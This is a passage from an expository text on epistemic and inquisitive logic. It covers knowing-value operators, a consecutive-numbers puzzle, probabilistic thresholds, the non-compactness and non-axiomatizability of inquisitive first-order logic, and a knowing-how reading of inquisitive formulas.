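The infinite case differs from that of Kw. Let c be a natural number, and consider the sentences "Ann knows the value of c", "Ann doesn't know that c is 0", "Ann doesn't know that c is 1", and so on for every number. These can't all be true, but any finite selection of them can be, because Ann might know that c is some number the selection doesn't mention. With Kw, three sentences are enough for a contradiction: "Ann knows whether p", "Ann doesn't know that p", and "Ann doesn't know that not-p".

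The example comes from Hongyi Wang (2026), in *Knowing-Value Logic with Successor Arithmetic*, which also describes how logicians dealt with announcements. Yanjing Wang and Jie Fan answered Plaza's open question about the axioms by adding a condition to the operator. Kv_i(φ, c) means that c has the same value at all the worlds i considers possible where φ is true. A burglar who doesn't know a password might still know it on the condition that it has four digits, perhaps because only one four-digit password fits the clues. The effect of an announcement is then easy to state:

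[φ]Kv_i c ↔ (φ → Kv_i(φ, c))

After a truthful announcement of φ, an agent knows the value of c exactly if she knew it beforehand on the condition that φ.

The 2026 system adds equality and a symbol for "the number after", so it can formalise puzzles about numbers. In one, Anne and Bill each receive one of two consecutive natural numbers, and both know this. Anne says she doesn't know Bill's number, and Bill says he doesn't know hers. Anne then says she knows his number, and Bill says he knows hers.

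If Anne had 0, she would have known at once that Bill had 1, so she has at least 1. If Bill had 0, he would know that she had 1. If he had 1, he would know that she had 2, since he has just learned that she doesn't have 0. So he has at least 2. When Anne then says that she knows his number, she must have 1 or 2. If she has 1, he has 2, and if she has 2, he has 3. With any larger number, she couldn't tell which of its two neighbours he had. The numbers are therefore either 1 and 2 or 2 and 3, so one of them is 2. Statements about who knows a value have ruled out every other possibility, although nobody has named a number.

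In inquisitive logic, knowing a value needs no new knowledge operator. Ciardelli and Kontinen (2026), in *Inquisitive first-order logic is neither compact nor recursively axiomatizable*, express the question "What is the value of c?" in two ways. The first is "there is an x such that c = x", with an inquisitive "there is", which a state supports only if the same object is the value of c at every world in the state. The second is ∀x ?(x = c), which is resolved by settling, for each object, whether it is the value of c. The two are equivalent as long as it is fixed which objects are identical. Knowing a PIN is therefore the same as knowing, for every possible number, whether it is the PIN.

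*Knowing Values and Public Inspection* (2016) discusses an operator by Alexandru Baltag that holds when an agent would know the value of one term if given the current values of some others. This is weaker than knowing that one question settles another. Suppose the organisers will hold a dinner if the speaker comes, but haven't decided what to do otherwise. The speaker is in fact coming. If Ann learned whether the speaker was coming, she would know whether there would be a dinner, so Baltag's condition holds. But K(?p → ?q) is false, because Ann can't rule out that the speaker will decline, and learning that wouldn't tell her whether there would be a dinner.

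High confidence in a value is different from high confidence in an answer to a yes-or-no question. Shanxia Wang (2026), in *A Dual-Threshold Probabilistic Knowing Value Logic*, considers an attacker trying to find out which disease somebody has. If the attacker gives three diseases probabilities of 62%, 23% and 15%, she has settled on one with more than 50% confidence, though she may be wrong. If the probabilities are 42%, 37% and 21%, she hasn't settled on any. A yes-or-no question has only two possible answers, so one of them would be above 50% unless they were equally likely. Wang's logic requires a threshold above 50% so that an agent can never settle on two values at once.

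### The costs

In classical logic, a valid formula stays valid if we replace one of its letters with any other formula. This rule, called uniform substitution, fails in inquisitive logic. The formula ¬¬p → p is valid because p stands for a statement. If we replace p with the question ?p, we get

¬¬?p → ?p

which is not valid. Every non-empty state contains a world, and a state with only that world supports ?p, so no non-empty state supports ¬?p. Every state therefore supports ¬¬?p, including states that leave the question open. Ciardelli proves that the double-negation law holds for statements and for nothing else. The usual rules for "and" and "if" still apply to questions, so the practical cost is mainly that anyone writing a proof has to keep track of which formulas are statements.

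Adding quantifiers brings greater drawbacks. Ciardelli and Kontinen settle two questions that had been open since 2009. They prove that full inquisitive first-order logic is not compact, which means that a conclusion can follow from infinitely many premises without following from any finite number of them. They also prove that it isn't recursively axiomatizable, so no system of axioms and rules that a computer could apply yields all its valid formulas. Ordinary first-order logic is both compact and recursively axiomatizable.

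Their proof relies on a formula that can express that there are only finitely many objects. Let a and b be two names whose values vary between worlds, and suppose that every possible pair of values occurs at some world. The formula is a conditional that a state supports if the following holds for each of its subsets:

If the values of a and b determine each other, and some object is never the value of a, then some object is never the value of b.

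This must be true if there are finitely many objects, because a and b take equally many values in any such subset, but it can be false if there are infinitely many. Suppose the objects are the natural numbers, and take the set of worlds where a is b + 1. The value of each determines the value of the other, but b takes every value and a is never 0.

Together with the premises "There are at least two objects", "There are at least three objects" and so on, this formula entails that some pair of values never occurs, because the premises can't all hold if every pair occurs. But any finite number of these premises can hold in a large enough finite domain where every pair does occur, so the conclusion needs infinitely many of them. The formula also yields the result about axioms, because if we could list all the valid formulas of inquisitive first-order logic, we could list all the first-order sentences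 that are true in every finite structure, and no algorithm can do that.

Ciardelli and Kontinen trace the difficulty to implications between questions. Such an implication amounts to a function from the answers of one question to the answers of another, and quantifying over all such functions goes beyond first-order logic. If we allow only statements in the "if" part of a conditional, the logic becomes compact and axiomatizable again. It can still express "whether every student passed", "which students passed" and "who is one student who passed", but it cannot express that answering one question settles another.

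We can also keep implications between questions and give up the inquisitive "there is", which forms questions that ask for an example. Ciardelli and Conti's logic of supervenience does this, and they give it a complete proof system. The negative results arise when a language allows free use of both constructions, so they don't affect yes-or-no questions or the dependences between them.

### Knowing how a statement is true

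Wang, Wang and Wang (2022), in *Inquisitive Logic as an Epistemic Logic of Knowing How*, explain the behaviour of questions without introducing a new kind of disjunction. A statement can be true in more than one way. "The speaker is coming or she isn't" can be true because she is coming or because she isn't. They add an operator Kh, where Kh α means that the agent knows how α is true. Compare the two conditions:

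- K α is true if, at every world the agent considers possible, α is true in some way.
- Kh α is true if there is some way for α to be true that applies at every world the agent considers possible.

An agent who has no news of the speaker knows that p ∨ ¬p but doesn't know how it is true, because p makes it true at one world and ¬p makes it true at another. Kh(p ∨ ¬p) is therefore equivalent to K p ∨ K ¬p, which is the definition of knowing whether p. Wang and colleagues assume that a simple statement such as p can be true in only one way, so Kh p is equivalent to K p.

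To know how a conditional is true, an agent needs a single method for turning any way for the "if" part to be true into a way for the "then" part to be true. In the dinner example, Ann has such a method for (p ∨ ¬p) → (q ∨ ¬q). If the speaker is coming, there will be a dinner, and if she isn't, there won't.

In some logics, "knowing how" means having a plan that is certain to achieve a goal, rather than having an ability. In these logics, everybody knows how to bring about p ∨ ¬p, since any plan achieves it.

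Wang and colleagues prove that a formula is valid in propositional inquisitive logic exactly when agents always know how it is true. They also show how to remove the "knows how" operator, Kh, step by step, leaving only "knows that". The result is a disjunction with one part for each resolution of the original formula. The reverse translation is not always possible, because inquisitive formulas without a knowledge operator can't express that an agent considers p possible. An agent who learns more may stop considering p possible, but more information never removes support for an inquisitive formula.

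The translation assumes that a simple statement can be true in only one way. Wang and colleagues note that the translation isn't available in related logics, such as intuitionistic logic, where a simple statement may have several proofs.

Kh and Ciardelli's K have the same truth conditions when applied to the same formula. Ciardelli has one knowledge operator and two kinds of "or", while Wang and colleagues have two knowledge operators and one symbol for "or". Ciardelli's formulas are closer to English sentences, in which "knows" combines with a clause that is already a question. Wang and colleagues keep the models and the "knows that" operator of ordinary epistemic logic, but we can't freely replace a formula after Kh with an equivalent one. For example, p ∨ ¬p and q ∨ ¬q are both true at every world, but somebody who knows how the first is true may not know how the second is.
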